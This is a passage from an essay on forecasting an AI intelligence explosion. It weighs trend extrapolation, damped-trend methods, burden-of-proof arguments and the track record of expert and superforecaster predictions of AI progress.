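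Sceptics can argue that old trends are no guide to a world with very different AI, but Yudkowsky uses the same argument against people who expect human-driven trends to continue at the human pace. When he first met Kurzweil, he asked why Kurzweil's chart showed Moore's law continuing unchanged after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would be what kept Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, because faster engineers should speed up Moore's law. A mind that runs a million times as fast as ours does a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if it still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

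Yudkowsky thinks a trend can be extended for as long as its causes stay the same. In *The Weak Inside View*, he says he wouldn't bet against someone in 2008 who extended Moore's law to 2015. He objects only to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky is right that there is no special reason to trust the old curve once the engineers change. But his critique doesn't establish which way the curve will bend, which would take a causal model. One commenter pointed out that computers already help to design chips, and that each generation needs more of this help just to keep up the old pace. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to settle the disagreement. Another commenter suggested that competition drives Moore's law. If so, a dominant AI with no rivals might go a long time without improving its chips.

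In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagines a defender of the explosion arguing that if chips had become harder to improve fast enough to prevent one, human engineers should have managed only slower-than-exponential progress. That would be true if the number of engineers had stayed constant, but Yudkowsky notes that Intel's research effort grew exponentially. In Jones's equation, if returns to research are 0.8 and research effort grows by 5% a year, efficiency grows by a steady 4% a year. With those same returns, handing the research to AI would bring an initial burst of progress and then a slowdown. So chips could be getting harder to improve fast enough to prevent an explosion, even though human engineers made exponential progress.

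Hanson objected that people can invent new theories far too easily. He wanted them to prove a theory on nearby, well-measured cases before applying it to the distant future, because "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Yudkowsky accepted that his model gave only vague, qualitative predictions. Jones's equation meets Hanson's demand better, since economists developed it for ordinary growth before anybody used it for AI. But the Lucas critique applies to it too, because its parameters come from data on human researchers.

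### Conservatism and damped trends

Sceptics can also appeal to general research on forecasting. In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) advise forecasters to be conservative and give 28 guidelines for doing so. They found 105 papers with experimental comparisons, of which 102 supported the guidelines. Replying to critics, Armstrong and colleagues estimate that breaking a single guideline typically raises forecast error by 44%, for example from 10% to about 14%.

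Under this rule, a "conservative" forecast is one consistent with everything known about the past and present, even if it predicts large changes. If there is good evidence that AI systems are speeding up AI research, a conservative forecaster has to use it. The rule therefore allows forecasters to predict that growth will speed up, as long as they don't ignore the record of past growth.

In 2009, J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and the physicist Willie Soon proposed no change as the benchmark forecast for global temperature over the next hundred years. Temperatures have since risen by several tenths of a degree, roughly as climate models predicted from the physics of greenhouse gases. A no-change forecast is a sensible default when nobody knows what drives a quantity, but it ignores useful knowledge when the causes are understood.

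Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, agree with the golden rule's main ideas for the average situation but warn against applying it automatically. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, question its scope and stress the importance of highly improbable events. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme departure from the average situation.

The most precise form of conservatism is a damped trend, in which the forecaster assumes that growth will gradually fade. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, recommends it as a more objective method than relying on a forecaster's judgement about when to reduce a trend. If L is the latest level and T the latest yearly change, the forecast for h years ahead is

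L + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × T

where φ is a number slightly below 1. With φ at 0.9, the bracket never exceeds 9, so the forecast never rises by more than nine years' worth of the current trend.

Damped trends have done well in the M-competitions, contests organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis in which experts test methods on the same data. The first, published in 1982, used 1,001 series from business, economics and demography. Contestants forecast up to 18 months ahead for monthly data, eight quarters for quarterly data and six years for yearly data.

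Those horizons are much too short to settle a dispute about hardware growth over several decades. If computing power has been doubling every two years, and damping with φ at 0.9 is applied to its logarithm, the damped forecast after six years is 4.3-fold growth and the undamped one is eightfold. After twenty years, they are about 15-fold and 1,000-fold, so good results over six years are weak evidence about which forecast to believe.

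The history of chips supports undamped extrapolation in one case and damping in another. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its 486 had 1.2 million in 1989, a 520-fold increase. Doubling every two years gives 512-fold growth, while the damped forecast gives only 14-fold. But for processor clock speed after 2004, damping would have cut the forecast for 2024 from about 600 gigahertz to about 29, much closer to the real figure of 6.2. A forecaster in 1971 or 2004 would have needed to know something about transistors to choose correctly. Farmer and Lafond's 20-year tests, which are more relevant here than the M-competitions, support only light damping.

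### Who has to prove what?

According to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson told its author that a doomsday scenario is hard to take seriously if its only support is "logical possibility" and it needs several unlikely assumptions. Dubhashi and Lappin make a similar complaint about superintelligence. They write that many threats are logically possible, so society should respond to those that scientists understand well enough to assess, such as climate change and gene editing.

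That is a reasonable way to decide what to work on, but it doesn't justify calling the chance of superintelligence "exceedingly small". They also say that AI is too immature for anyone to make a credible risk assessment. If so, they can't credibly assess the risk as tiny.

They add that most leading AI researchers share their view. A 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues suggests otherwise. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them at every task. That is low, but few people would call it exceedingly small.

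Häggström replied to Dubhashi and Lappin that superintelligence is either hard, so that people won't achieve it by 2100 except by extreme luck, or relatively easy, so that they could. He saw no reason to assume it is hard until somebody proves it is easy. An equally stubborn opponent could assume it is easy until somebody finds an insurmountable obstacle, and could dismiss every argument for difficulty as a mere logical possibility.

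Häggström compared the debate about AI risk with the one about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. Physicists answered with detailed arguments that the danger was tiny. He said nobody had produced similar arguments for AI, so people who dismissed the risk were relying on a hunch.

He is right that both sides bear the burden of proof equally, but that doesn't make their hypotheses equally probable. Someone who gives even odds for superintelligence by 2100 because they have no evidence could give even odds for 2050 or 2200 for the same reason, and those answers are consistent only if superintelligence has no chance of arriving between those dates. An intelligence explosion is also a more specific claim than superintelligence by 2100, because people might reach superintelligence slowly and without a self-improvement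 loop. Sumpter's point that each added detail lowers a story's probability applies here.

The burden of proof should depend on the strength of the claim. Fisher and Severini say that people who think AI will inevitably transform society have much more to prove than those who think it only likely. The same should hold for sceptics. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 1% is claiming to be 99% sure that it won't happen, and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

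We can express the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence in terms of odds. The odds of a claim after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the odds start at 1,000 to one against, evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true makes them even. The maxim is correct, but we can't use it to work out how extraordinary a claim is to begin with.

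In Hanson's own data, the chance of another jump to faster growth depends heavily on whether we count by years or by doublings. In IEEE Spectrum, he counts nine doublings of the human economy in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. That makes two jumps in 26 doublings, or in about two million years. The chance of another jump in any given century is about one in 10,000 if we count by years, but about 40% if we count by doublings, because a modern century contains nearly seven of them.

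Counting by doublings seems more sensible, because inventions come from economic activity rather than the passage of time. But that is a causal judgement, which doesn't follow from the maxim.

### The record of AI predictions

Sceptics often point out that predictions of human-level AI have been failing for decades. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong behind the Golden Rule) and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. They concluded that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and that current predictions resembled those that had already failed.

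AI Impacts later found that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. Its own analysis found that researchers working on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. This difference could arise because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so it doesn't show that their dates are more accurate.

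The clustering of forecasts at about 20 years away is also weaker evidence of foolishness than it looks. Suppose that human-level AI requires a breakthrough with a 3% chance of happening each year. The median wait is then 23 years, whether someone asks in 1960 or 2010, so a rational forecaster would keep saying "about 23 years". There would also be a 16% chance of going 60 years without success. The long record of failure is therefore some, but not very strong, evidence that the yearly chance was lower than 3%.

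Expert panels avoid the bias of studying only people who chose to publish a prediction, but their answers can depend on how the question is worded. In Grace's survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When the question was about automating every job, the same 50% chance was about 120 years away. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the wording explains much of the 75-year gap.

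More recent panels have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2.3% on average, and AI experts said 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute said recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

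The panel's underestimates of benchmark scores weaken the case for relying on expert caution and for treating conservative forecasts as the safest. Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, and here that made them less accurate than the specialists. But benchmark scores are easier to improve than useful work, so underestimating them doesn't prove that the panel will be equally wrong about the economy.

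Surprisingly good benchmark results don't show that an explosion is coming. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an explosion, 40% to fast but steady progress and 40% to stagnation. A model then does surprisingly well on a benchmark, a result with an 80% chance under either an explosion or steady progress and a 20% chance under stagnation. The probability of an explosion rises to 29%, steady progress rises to 57%, and stagnation falls to 14%. A second such result raises the probability of an explosion to 32%. More of these results can never raise it above one third, because they are equally likely under steady progress.

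To update the odds of an explosion versus steady progress, a forecaster needs results that are more likely under one than the other. One such result would be each doubling in software efficiency taking less time than the last, while research staff and compute grow no faster than before. A forecaster can predict every benchmark correctly for five years without testing whether doublings are speeding up in this way.
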